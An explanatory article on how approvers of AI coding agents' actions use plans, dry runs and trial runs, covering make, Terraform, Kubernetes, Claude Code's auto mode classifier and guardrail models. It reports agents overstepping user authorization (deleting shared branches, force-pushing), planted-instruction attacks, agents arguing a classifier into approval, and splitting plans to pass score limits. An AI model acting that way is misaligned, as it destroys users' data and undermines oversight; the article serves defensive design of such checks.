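# Plans, dry runs and trial runs as previews of an AI agent's actions

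## What a preview is and where it fits in an agent's approval

An AI agent is a language model that can act on a computer as well as write text. It edits files, runs programs, changes databases and sends requests to other services, usually to finish a task that a person described in a sentence or two. A wrong action can delete work or leak a password, so most agent products include a check before a proposed action runs. The approver is the person, fixed rule or other model that makes that check. A preview describes what the action would change and is available before the change becomes lasting. Engineers disagree about whether approvers should rely on previews, or whether the action's name, its text and the conversation around it are enough.

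### The approval loop

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle for coding agents, the dominant kind today. The user starts the agent in a project folder and types a request. A program around the model, the harness, passes the request to the model along with a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as a file path or a line for the shell, the program that runs typed commands. The harness may then ask for approval. If the approver allows the call, the harness executes it and returns the output to the model, which then proposes its next call. One session can include hundreds of these rounds.

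An agent can continue its task after an action is blocked. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the automatic approver sends the model a reason for the refusal, and the model tries to find a safer approach. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a false block, in which the approver stops a harmless action, sets the agent back by a single retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user to step in.

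The approver is less often a person than it used to be. Claude Code used to ask its user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start with a classifier in the user's place, a model that allows or blocks actions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate settings for what a command can technically reach (the sandbox mode) and when the agent must ask for approval (the approval policy). The agent asks the user by default, but OpenAI also lets a reviewer agent answer instead.

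Many of an agent's actions never reach an approver. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) sorts actions into three tiers: read-only, edits and tests inside an isolated workspace, and full access, which includes network access, credentials, deployment and destructive file operations. It recommends mandatory human approval only for full access, because the consequences of those actions can extend beyond the sandbox.

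An approved action's effect on the system depends on the tool. A file edit call contains the new text, so the approver can read the change. A shell command may contain little more than a name, and its effect depends on the code that name runs on that particular machine.

### One command, two workspaces

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) opens with a small example of the difficulty. A user asks an agent to remove build artifacts, the files that compiling a program leaves behind, and to recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. Make is a tool for building programs. It reads a project file called the Makefile, which lists targets and the commands to run for each one. `make clean` runs whatever commands this Makefile lists under `clean`, and `&&` starts the rebuild only if that step succeeds.

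In workspace B, the clean target deletes `build/`, a folder of files that the project can regenerate. In workspace A, it deletes the source code in `src/` and the history in `.git/` that could have restored it, so the work is lost unless somebody has a copy elsewhere.

The name `clean` is some evidence of what the command will do, because GNU, the free-software project behind a widely used version of make, publishes a convention for it. GNU's *Standard Targets for Users* specifies that `clean` should delete the files that building the program normally creates and leave the recorded configuration alone. The example in GNU's *Rules for Cleaning the Directory* is a single line that removes a compiled text editor and its object files. An approver who allows `make clean` because of its name is trusting that the Makefile's author followed the convention. That trust is probably justified most of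 the time, but make does not enforce the convention and runs whatever commands are listed under that name.

A command's effect depends on both the command and the state of the workspace. An approver that sees only the command cannot tell A from B. Allowing both loses the source code in A, and blocking both is a false block in B. A stricter or more intelligent approver would have the same problem, because it still could not see the state of the workspace. Wu and colleagues add that knowing the effect is not enough either. Deleting the same files can be exactly what one user asked for and a disaster for another, so the approver has to compare the effect with the request.

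In this example, the approver could catch the problem by reading the Makefile, since a line that deletes `src/` is hard to miss. Reading works less well when the Makefile calls a script that calls another script, or when the target runs a compiled program whose source is unavailable. Wu and colleagues built both arrangements into their tests for this reason. Reading further into the code is a more thorough form of text-based approval, but the approver still has to infer the command's effects because nobody has yet observed them.

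### Three kinds of preview

Previews differ in how much of the action really runs.

A computed plan carries out none of the action. The tool that would make the changes works out what they would be and prints a list. A familiar example is `terraform plan`, which shows the servers, networks and other resources that Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for managing them, would create, alter or destroy. It compares a written configuration with the recorded and actual state, and HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* notes that the command does not carry out the changes it proposes.

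In a dry run, the real system processes the request but does not save the result. Kubernetes, which runs software in containers across many machines, offers this as `--dry-run=server`. According to Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019), the server fills in default values, validates the object, passes it through the admission chain (further checks and automatic edits that apply to each request) and returns the finished object without storing it. A dry run can therefore reveal that the server would reject or alter a request. It does not show how the software would behave when running, because the dry run does not start it.

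A trial run executes the action for real but lets someone inspect the result before it becomes permanent. In a database transaction, for example, a person can run a deletion, look at what is left, and then keep the change (a commit) or discard it (a rollback). Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs shell commands this way in a container that it can restore. In workspace A, `make clean` would delete `src/` and `.git/` in the container, and the approver would see both deletions before they became permanent.

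The labels for previews are unreliable. Wu and colleagues, like many programmers, call make's own preview option, `-n`, a dry run, but it is closer to a computed plan, because make works out which commands it would need and prints them. That might be enough for workspace A, since the deletion command would appear on the screen. But make prints the commands, not their effects. If the clean target calls `./cleanup.sh`, make prints only that line, and the approver has just the script's name to judge. A worse problem is that recipe lines beginning with a plus sign, or containing `$(MAKE)`, run even under `-n`, according to GNU's documentation. A Makefile with a plus sign in front of its deletion line would therefore delete the source code during the preview.

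A language model can also write a preview by forecasting what an action will do. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) contrasts such forecasts with evidence from running the proposed action in a separate copy of the current state. Like a computed plan, a forecast executes nothing. But Terraform computes its plan and later makes the changes itself, whereas a forecasting model has no control over what the command does and can be wrong about it.

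### Where the practice came from

Previews are older than AI agents. According to Feldman's *Make*, the build tool make exists because programmers easily lose track of which files need reprocessing after a change. Make sets off a long chain of commands, so its users have good reason to want to see those commands first. The manual page *make(1)* (1990) already lists the option to print the commands without executing them, and Oracle's *Programming Utilities Guide* recommends it for finding out what make would do.

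The idea of provisional change comes from databases. A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, and it allows the changes to be checked before they are committed. *GOEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this all-or-nothing property, called atomicity, to tasks that agents carry out in several steps.

The habit of reviewing a list of changes before approving them comes in large part from infrastructure as code, in which teams describe their servers, networks and databases in text files and a tool changes the real ones to match. A small edit to a file can destroy a production database, so HashiCorp suggests that teams share the plan, which lists the proposed changes, for review before anyone applies it.

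In most of these settings, the person reading the preview had written the change, or worked beside the person who had, and knew roughly what the list should contain. An agent's approver knows less, because it has only the user's short request and a command that neither the user nor the approver wrote.

### Three positions and what divides them

One camp would judge an action by its name or text. Claude Code's auto mode is the most developed example. Its classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes tool outputs because hostile instructions tend to enter there. The classifier still tries to work out an action's real consequences. If the agent wrote a script earlier in the session, the classifier takes the script's text into account because it is in the record. It would not see the contents of a Makefile that was in the project before the session began,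 because those would reach the agent as tool output. Anthropic now also shows the classifier the repository's current status before a command that could discard uncommitted work, so in those cases it uses information about the system's state as well as the command's text.

A second camp would judge the action by its previewed effect. Wu and colleagues think the approver should ask what security-relevant effects this command will have on this workspace, and whether they fall within the user's request. They think the approver should answer this by observation.

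The remaining position is to limit what the agent can reach, let it act, and undo what went wrong. Patil and colleagues argue that people find it much easier to check an outcome than to check code in advance, so they would let actions run and let the user undo them. When an action can't be undone, they would limit the damage, for instance by letting an agent read email but not send it. On this view, `make clean` runs in workspace A, and the user restores the files afterwards from a saved version. This position can overlap with previewing. The filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built lets the agent run commands freely but stages every file change for the user to review before committing. The session as a whole is therefore a trial run, even though each command is handled by limiting and undoing.

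The choice between these positions depends on four questions, and the first is whether seeing effects leads to better decisions. An approver can see a deletion and still misjudge whether the user wanted it, although the Makefile case suggests that seeing effects must help. Evidence from execution could also carry text planted by an attacker to the approver, a route that Anthropic chose to block. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their effects report has this weakness, and they did not test against such an attacker.

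A preview also leaves out external effects, which occur outside the system it covers. Suppose the clean target also posts a message to the company's chat. A trial run with a working network connection would send the message before anyone had approved it, and rolling back would not unsend it. Wu and colleagues disable the network inside their container and report the attempted connection instead. This protects outside systems, but the approver never sees how the command behaves when the connection succeeds.

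A preview can also go out of date. A colleague may replace the Makefile between the preview and the real run, and HashiCorp warns that other changes to the target system can make the final effect differ from an earlier plan. Caper avoids a second run by keeping the state that the approved trial produced. Plans and dry runs produce no such state, so somebody still has to carry out the action later, when the system may have changed.

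Finally, a preview helps a human approver only if that person reads it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that people pay more attention when they see something more informative than a command, because a user may reject a plan out of dislike for the approach. The plans are also the agent's proposals for tackling a task rather than lists of changes that a tool computed. It is therefore unclear whether the same users would notice `src/` in a list of deleted files, particularly if such a list appeared after each of several hundred commands.

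## Judging an action by its name or text

Suppose an agent proposes to send a project's `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords and access keys, to an unfamiliar web address. An approver can refuse this from the command alone, without opening the file or knowing what the receiving server would do with it. Because the refusal comes before the command runs, the file has not left the machine. Anthropic uses almost the same case to explain why its classifier rarely needs the output of earlier tool calls. Sending secrets to an outside address goes against what the user wants, whatever led the agent to try it.

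Text-based approval also works in many places where previews don't. A trial run needs a copy of the system or a way to restore it, and a plan or dry run needs a tool whose makers built one. An agent that sends an email, pays a bill or taps a button in a phone app usually has neither. But the agent always has to write the text of an action before the action can happen, so there is always text to check. A fixed check takes as little as a few thousandths of a second, and a model takes up to a second or two.

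The methods range from matching a command's name to forecasting its result, and they differ mainly in how much information they use besides the name.

### Rules and declared labels

The simplest approver is a list of rules. An allow rule lets matching actions through, and a deny rule blocks them. Claude Code comes with a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and users can add their own rules.

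A narrow allow rule, such as one for a code formatter, is fairly safe because the command does much the same thing every time. Many users write broader rules. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands, with 5% allowing any command and another 43% allowing an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is nearly as permissive as allowing any command, because an interpreter runs whatever program it receives. Auto mode ignores these broad rules so that the commands still go to its classifier.

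Deny rules suit actions that are wrong in almost any context. Anthropic has one against sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and a user who wants to do this anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Few actions are this clear-cut. CARE, one of the systems Wu and colleagues compared with Caper, applies fixed rules to a command's syntax, file paths and provenance, and sends a language model the cases those rules can't settle.

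A tool's maker can also label the tool. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, which programs called servers provide. A blog post by the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes four yes-or-no hints that servers have been able to attach to a tool since March 2025.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Value assumed if the server gives none |
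|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool interacts with outside entities | True |

A client can skip the confirmation for a read-only tool and show a warning for a destructive one. If a tool has no labels, the client should treat it as destructive. The maintainers admit that clients vary in how strictly they do this and that many servers don't label their tools.

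A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, so the specification requires clients to treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The maintainers say hints can inform a decision, but anyone who needs a guarantee should use network controls or a sandbox.

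Even an accurate label describes the tool, not each call. A tool that deletes files gets the same "destructive" label whether the agent uses it on a scratch file or on the only copy of a customer database. Risk also depends on what else is in the session. Searching a mailbox is harmless by itself but becomes risky when the session also includes text written by a stranger and a tool that can send data out. A working group is considering whether some labels should be evaluated at runtime, which could let them reflect the call as well as the tool.

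### Checking whether a command is valid

A static verifier examines a command without running it or relying on anyone's description of what it does. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes one with three checks. The first uses the shell's own parser to test whether the command is well formed. The second looks up whether the named program is installed. The third compares the command's options, such as `-r`, with those listed in the program's help text.

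Althoubi tested the verifier on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. Of these, 1,986 were valid commands from a human-written collection. The rest were altered copies, divided equally among commands with a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an unsupported long option and an unsupported short option. The verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. The parser and the lookup together caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones. All 198 false alarms occurred because the option check had failed to extract a real option from the help text. When the verifier abstained on one ambiguous kind of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% of valid commands and it caught just as many errors. The median check took 2.55 milliseconds.

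These figures, including the 95.8%, measure the detection of invalid commands, so they don't show what share of harmful commands a static verifier would stop. A computer can't carry out an invalid command as written, so it normally stops with an error, which the agent can read before trying again. A harmful command is usually valid, since it has to run to do damage. The earlier example, `make clean`, would pass all three checks in both workspaces because the command is well formed, make is installed, and there are no options to look up.

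Althoubi acknowledges this, and says the verifier doesn't cover valid commands with harmful effects. It is meant as a lightweight first layer, with harm to be assessed by other means. It is also unclear how many real mistakes the verifier would catch, because Althoubi made the invalid commands artificially, and the one small sample from a real model, 42 commands, contained no invalid ones.

Althoubi's tests of file edits show how much an instruction's effect can depend on the state of the system. An agent can specify an edit by quoting the old code or by giving line numbers. After a file had shifted by one line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files without raising an error. Edits that quoted the old code exactly either worked or failed with a warning. An instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 looks the same before and after the shift, so an approver who reads only the instruction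 can't tell that it now replaces the wrong code.

### Guardrail models

Judging harm takes some interpretation, which is the job of a guardrail model, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Wu and colleagues tested guardrail models that work in different ways. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy that the developer supplies. Qwen3Guard uses a fixed list of harm categories. TS-Guard, built for agents, scores a proposed tool call in light of the request and the earlier steps.

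*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested five guardrail models on Agent-SafetyBench, which contains only unsafe cases. The best, PolyGuard, flagged 40.6%. Qwen3Guard flagged 19.5% in its strict setting and 32.0% in its loose one. The same models caught between 66% and 89% of planted instructions, a kind of attack that tends to be visible in the wording.

Most of the danger in an agent's work may not be visible in this way. When Yu and colleagues sorted 150 high-risk phone tasks by hand, only 14 had a dangerous instruction, such as sending someone a death threat. The other 136 began with an ordinary request like "Please check the latest post on PhotoNote", and the risk came from what the agent saw on the screen and did next. A guardrail that reads only the request should let those 136 through, because nothing is wrong with the request. To catch the risk, it has to consider the proposed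 action and some of its circumstances.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic has published more about auto mode's errors than is usual for such products. Auto mode started as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and became generally available on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's engineering post describes how an action passes through auto mode.

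Permission rules apply first and allow read-only tools. File edits inside the project folder also skip the classifier, because the user can review them later through version control. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

Anthropic withholds both tool outputs and the agent's own prose from the classifier. Withholding the prose stops the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on a set of actions that exceeded the user's request when it also saw the prose and tool outputs. When it saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

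Under its instructions, the classifier first determines what the action would really do, then compares this with the block rules, looks for an exception, and decides whether the user authorized it. More than twenty default block rules cover actions such as irreversibly deleting data, sending data outside, weakening security settings and pushing changes past a review. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the local copies.

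The classifier works in two stages to save time. In the first, it decides whether to allow or block the action with a single token, and is told to block when in doubt. If it chooses to block, it receives the same material again and reasons before making a final decision. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%.

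The second stage also releases some actions that the first had rightly stopped. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. On real overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had allowed, it rose from 6.6% to 17%.

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also wasn't random, since Anthropic collected actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterward.

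In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly recognized the deletion or other dangerous change but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes, without meaning that it may force-push, or overwrite the history stored on the server. In such cases, a preview would have added little to the information the classifier already had, so this evidence supports previews less than the 17% miss rate might suggest.

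Auto mode, which replaces human approval, caught more dangerous commands than people did in a study that Anthropic published in August 2026. Each of 1,053 paid testers received one permission prompt containing a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and the commands were meant to look dangerous, so we can't infer much from either figure about subtle mistakes.

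In another test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The improvement came mostly from giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The text of a push command may not show this.

Removing tool outputs should make the classifier harder to manipulate, but this benefit is hard to measure. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models through planted instructions succeeded with auto mode on. Even with all permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%.

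### Forecasting the effect

An approver can go further and forecast what the action will do, for instance by reading the Makefile behind `make clean`. Because nothing has to run, forecasting needs no sandbox and can cover emails and payments. *R-WoM* (2025), a study of computer-use agents, gives the usual reason for forecasting, which is that many real actions are irreversible or hard to undo, and this rules out learning by trial and error.

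In ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2024), a language model emulated the execution of tool calls so that researchers could find an agent's risky actions. As Wu and colleagues note, the result was what the model expected the call to do, which may differ from what the code does. More recent systems use models trained or prompted specifically to predict the next state of a computer or phone, usually called world models.

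*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict the effects of actions by an agent that operates a desktop computer or a browser. The model predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term consequences for the task, and both are compared with a list of safety policies. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and revises its plan. In one example, an agent upgrades the computer's main Python installation to get a project working. The upgrade succeeds, but other programs that depended on the old version break later.

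This example shows an advantage of forecasting over observation, because a forecaster can mention an effect that hasn't happened yet. A trial run would show the upgrade succeeding, and it might show nothing wrong unless somebody also started the other programs. It might also show nothing wrong when an agent deletes old logs, even though a future auditor would have nothing to examine.

SafePred's measured gains are smaller than its headline results suggest. On OS-Harm, a test of computer-use safety, agents complied with the policies in 99% of tasks with SafePred, 93% with HarmonyGuard, a guardrail that doesn't forecast, and 87% with no guardrail. The published percentages imply that 44 tasks involved the delayed risks that motivated the work. Agents complied in all 44 with SafePred, and in 41 with either HarmonyGuard or no guardrail. Chen and colleagues also had several guardrails label actions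 as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time, HarmonyGuard 89.5% and gpt-oss-safeguard 89.4%, though gpt-oss-safeguard raised fewer false alarms.

SeerGuard does something similar for phones. Its model takes the current screen and a proposed tap, describes the next screen in words and judges whether the result is safe, which takes about 1.7 seconds per step. Yu and colleagues tested the forecasts separately with yes-or-no questions about the next screen. Their model answered 76.2% correctly, compared with 72.7% for GPT-5.1 and 83.2% for people. The human error rate suggests that a screen and a tap often don't determine the next screen.

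SeerGuard prevented many harmful outcomes at a considerable price in false blocks. Yu and colleagues summarize the two kinds of error in a single cost score:

cost = α × (share of high-risk tasks completed) + (1 − α) × (share of low-risk tasks refused)

A larger α gives more weight to harm. When Gemini 3.1 was the agent, SeerGuard reduced the cost from 0.368 to 0.180 at α = 0.8, but only from 0.230 to 0.210 at α = 0.5, where refusals of low-risk tasks count for more. These costs imply that the agent completed 46% of the high-risk tasks without SeerGuard and 16% with it, while its refusals of low-risk tasks rose from none to 26%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how disruptive a false block is. SeerGuard ends the task when it blocks an action, so a false block is more disruptive there than in Claude Code, where it leads to a single retry.

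A model can predict the result of an action well and still be poor at judging whether the action is safe. Yu and colleagues also tested MobileWorld, a model trained to predict phone screens but not to assess risk. It answered 71.4% of questions about the next screen correctly, slightly more than the 70.2% for the general model it was based on. But it recognized only 51.0% of unsafe task recordings, compared with 63.7% for the general model.

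Forecasters are starting to cover more kinds of environment. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a single model that predicts how seven kinds of environment respond to an agent's actions, including command lines, web pages, Android phones and desktop computers. The team trained it on more than ten million records of real interactions. The model is mainly meant for training agents in simulation, but an approver could also use its predictions. For a command line, the model can be given a description of the starting state, including the installed packages and file layout.

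### When the text does not contain the effect

The main objection to all of these methods is that the text of an action may not show what it will do. The `make clean` example shows this for an approver that sees only the command. A forecaster that also reads the project's files still can't see the rows of a live database or the response of a remote service, so it has to assume the command will do what such commands usually do. That assumption works for ordinary commands but not for the unusual ones that the approver most needs to catch.

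One remedy is to base the forecast on records of what the system did before. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a model that looks up rules reconstructed from real interactions, reads a stored account of the current state, and then specifies which parts of that state the action will change. Its instructions forbid guessing from a description. This should help when software still behaves as it did when the records were made, but it will help less when the software has changed since then, as with a recently rewritten script.

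The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that errors accumulate when a model predicts several steps ahead, and that a system choosing among actions can favor those whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. An approver that lets the agent try again after a refusal might have the same problem. If the agent keeps proposing alternatives until one passes, that one may be safe, or the forecaster may have failed to predict its danger.

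A cautious forecaster can block whatever it can't read, but this stops harmless programs as well as dangerous ones. This happened when Wu and colleagues had a model predict a command's effects from the command and its files. Harm fell sharply, but the approver still blocked most of the harmless commands in their test.

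## Judging an action by a plan or dry run that the tool computes

Suppose a user asks an agent to encrypt a company's customer database, which runs on a cloud service that can't encrypt existing databases. The company manages its systems with Terraform, so the agent changes `encrypted = false` to `encrypted = true` in a configuration file and proposes `terraform apply`, the command that makes the real systems match the file. If the command runs, Terraform will delete the customer database and create an empty, encrypted one in its place. An approver who reads only the edit and the command will see a small security improvement.

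The command `terraform apply` looks the same whether it will add one alert or delete every server, much as `make clean` looked the same in both workspaces. A plan shows the difference, and the approver can get one without a sandbox or a second copy of the database.

### How Terraform computes a plan

Terraform works from the configuration, the state file and the live objects. The configuration describes the systems the team wants. The state file, kept from earlier runs, records which real object belongs to each configuration entry. The live objects are the servers and databases that exist now, and Terraform reads their settings from the cloud service.

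According to HashiCorp, Terraform by default first reads the live objects to update its record. It then compares the configuration with that record and proposes changes to remove the differences. In the example, the state file links `cloud_database.customers` to the database `db-118`. Terraform looks up `db-118` and finds that encryption is off, whereas the configuration sets it to on.

Terraform then has to determine whether it can change the setting on the existing database or must replace the database. It relies on the provider, a plug-in for a particular cloud service that contains rules about which settings can change in place. Two HashiCorp tutorials for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, show both outcomes. In *Manage infrastructure*, changing a server's size from `t2.micro` to `t2.large` is an update in place. In *Change infrastructure*, choosing a different system image makes Terraform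 destroy the server and create a new one. Both edits change a single value. An experienced engineer may know which edit replaces the server, but nobody can remember this for every setting of every cloud service.

The state file also lets Terraform find resources to delete. If the state file lists a database and the configuration no longer does, Terraform plans to destroy it. An agent that removes a block while tidying a configuration file has therefore proposed deleting the resource the block described. Renaming an entry can have the same result. Unless the configuration records the move, Terraform treats the old name as a removed resource and the new name as one to create.

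Some options make a plan list fewer changes than it should. With `-refresh=false`, Terraform saves time by not reading the live objects, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may be incomplete or incorrect. With `-target`, Terraform considers only the chosen resources and their dependencies. An agent could add either option for an innocent reason, such as speed, and the approver might not notice that anything was missing. It is safer for the harness to run the plan command itself, with the default options, than to accept a plan from the agent.

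### Reading a plan

Suppose the user also asked for a larger web server and an alert for a full disk. The invented plan below covers all three requests.

```
Terraform will perform the following actions:

  # cloud_alert.disk_full will be created
  + resource "cloud_alert" "disk_full" {
      + id        = (known after apply)
      + threshold = 90
    }

  # cloud_server.web will be updated in-place
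  ~ resource "cloud_server" "web" {
        id   = "srv-204"
      ~ size = "small" -> "medium"
        # (6 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

  # cloud_database.customers must be replaced
-/+ resource "cloud_database" "customers" {
      ~ id        = "db-118" -> (known after apply)
      ~ encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
        # (9 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

Plan: 2 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
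```

A `+` marks a resource that Terraform will create, and a `~` marks a change to an existing one. A `-/+` means Terraform will destroy the resource and then create a replacement. A `-` on its own, which doesn't occur in this plan, means Terraform will destroy the resource without replacing it. The symbols also appear beside individual settings, where an arrow separates the old value from the new one. Terraform prints `(known after apply)` for values that the cloud service will choose only when it creates the object.

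The comment `# forces replacement` marks the setting that causes the deletion. In HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, the same comment appears next to a changed secret key, which Terraform can't update in place either. This comment is probably the most useful part of the plan for an approver, because an approver who refuses can pass the reason back to the agent. The agent can then look for another way to make the change, such as creating an encrypted database and copying the records across before anyone deletes the old one.

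The last line counts the changes. It includes the replaced database under both "add" and "destroy", so only one of the "2 to add" resources is new to the system. The line doesn't name the resource that Terraform will destroy. It would be the same if Terraform were replacing a scratch server instead of the customer database, so an approver can't rely on the totals.

### Reading the same plan with a program

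A fixed rule or a harness can read the plan as JSON, a standard text format for structured data. The command `terraform show -json` converts a saved plan. The entry for the database would look roughly like this, with most settings left out:

```
{
  "address": "cloud_database.customers",
  "type": "cloud_database",
  "change": {
    "actions": ["delete", "create"],
    "before": { "id": "db-118", "encrypted": false },
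    "after": { "encrypted": true },
    "after_unknown": { "id": true },
    "replace_paths": [["encrypted"]]
  },
  "action_reason": "replace_because_cannot_update"
}
```

The `actions` field lets a program sort entries by effect. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* lists the possible values. `no-op` and `read` leave the resource unchanged, while `create`, `update` and `delete` have their ordinary meanings. A replacement contains both `delete` and `create`, in the order Terraform will carry them out. HashiCorp chose this format so that a program can search for `delete` and find every entry that deletes an existing object, including replacements.

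Of the remaining fields, `before` and `after` hold the old and new settings, and `replace_paths` points to the setting that forced the replacement. `action_reason` holds a code for the reason, such as the resource no longer being in the configuration. HashiCorp warns that these codes are only hints for display and that the set may change, so a rule should depend on `actions` instead.

A program can also check whether the plan as a whole is fit for approval. The `errored` field is true if planning failed. The `complete` field is false if Terraform predicts that the systems will need another round of planning and applying to match the configuration. Approving an incomplete plan approves only part of the work, so the approver should see the next plan too.

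A JSON plan can mislead a check and expose secrets. In one part of the file, values that Terraform doesn't know yet look the same as values that nobody set, so a rule against public addresses could pass a server whose address is still undecided. HashiCorp also cautions that the plan file contains passwords and keys in readable form, even if the configuration marks them as sensitive and Terraform hides them on the screen. A harness that sends the whole file to a model for review would send these secrets too, so it should first remove the values that the fields `before_sensitive` and `after_sensitive` identify.

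### Scoring a plan

Sorting by `actions` leads to simple rules. Spacelift, which sells a service for running Terraform, publishes one rule that requires human review for every update or delete, and another that warns when a plan contains more than 50 changes. Such rules don't account for how much each change matters. Under the first rule, adding a label to a test server requires human review, just as deleting a database does.

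A score can take some of this into account. Open Policy Agent is a program that applies written rules to structured data, and HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, can pass it the plan and details of the run in a single JSON file, as HashiCorp's *Defining OPA Policies* describes. A tutorial, Open Policy Agent's *Terraform*, adds up weighted changes to estimate a plan's "blast radius", or how much damage it could do:

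score = sum over resource types of (delete weight × deletions + create weight × creations + modify weight × modifications)

The tutorial gives weights to only two types of resource. For an auto-scaling group, which is a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand, deletion counts 100, creation 10 and modification 1. For a single server, deletion counts 10, and creation and modification count 1 each. The rule authorizes a plan if the score is below 30 and the plan doesn't touch IAM, the AWS system that controls who may do what.

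The tutorial's harmless plan creates one group and one server and scores 11. The rejected plan only creates more resources, so it isn't destructive. The table adds three plans scored by the same rule.

| Plan | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create one group and one server | 10 + 1 | 11 | Allowed |
| Create three groups and one server | 30 + 1 | 31 | Blocked |
| Delete one group and one server | 100 + 10 | 110 | Blocked |
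| Replace one server | 10 + 1 | 11 | Allowed |
| Replace the customer database | No weight for databases | 0 | Allowed |

The rule handles the third plan well without using the command that the agent typed. But replacing a server scores the same as the harmless plan, because its deletion and creation also add up to 11. That score may be fine for one of twenty identical web servers, but not for a server whose own disk holds the company's only copy of some data.

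The worst mistake is in the last row, where the most damaging plan in the table scores 0 because the rule ignores resource types without a weight. The tutorial covers groups and servers, and a team with databases would be expected to add a weight for them. If the team gave database deletions a weight of 100, the rule would block the encryption change. It would also block the replacement of an empty test database, because the score depends on the type of resource and the number of changes. A plan lists a database's settings but doesn't show how many records it holds or whether anyone could restore them from elsewhere.

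A team could label its important databases and write a stricter rule for them. This would probably help, but the decision would then depend on people labelling the databases correctly. The tool labels in the Model Context Protocol have the same weakness.

An agent that keeps trying can also get past a score limit by splitting its work into smaller plans. A plan to delete ten servers scores 100 and fails, but five plans to delete two servers each would score 20 apiece and pass, with the same result. The agent may do this without trying to evade the rule, since splitting the work is an obvious next step when a large plan fails and the harness returns the reason. Limiting the total score for a session or a day would prevent this, but it would also interrupt long sessions more often.

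Rules can also fail without anyone noticing. The tutorial's IAM check looks for resources whose type is exactly `aws_iam`, but Terraform's types for AWS permissions have longer names, such as `aws_iam_role`. As printed, the rule would score a new administrator role at 0 and let it through. In HCP Terraform, a policy passes when its query returns an empty list, so a policy whose query misspells a resource type can pass even when the plan contains the change it was meant to block. Teams can catch such errors by running each rule on a plan it should block.

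A rule that reads a plan may still end up judging text. Another example from Open Policy Agent rejects any security group, AWS's term for a set of firewall rules, if its description contains "HTTP". It catches a group that opens web ports to everybody, but would let the same open ports pass if the description left out that word. The plan also lists the ports, so a rule meant to stop exposure should check those.

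### Kubernetes' server-side dry run

Terraform keeps its own record and computes the differences, while a Kubernetes dry run relies on the server that would make the change. An agent usually works through `kubectl`, a command-line program that sends requests to the cluster's API server. The server stores objects, which describe what should be running, such as three copies of a web application.

Kubernetes has a client-side and a server-side dry run, and they reveal very different amounts. With `--dry-run=client`, as Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018) specifies, `kubectl` prints the object that it would send and doesn't send it. With `--dry-run=server`, it submits the request and the server goes through the following steps:

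1. The server checks whether the caller has permission to make the real change.
2. It combines the change with the existing object, if there is one, and fills in default values.
3. Admission controllers, which apply the cluster's own policies, edit the object where they need to. One might add a memory limit, for example.
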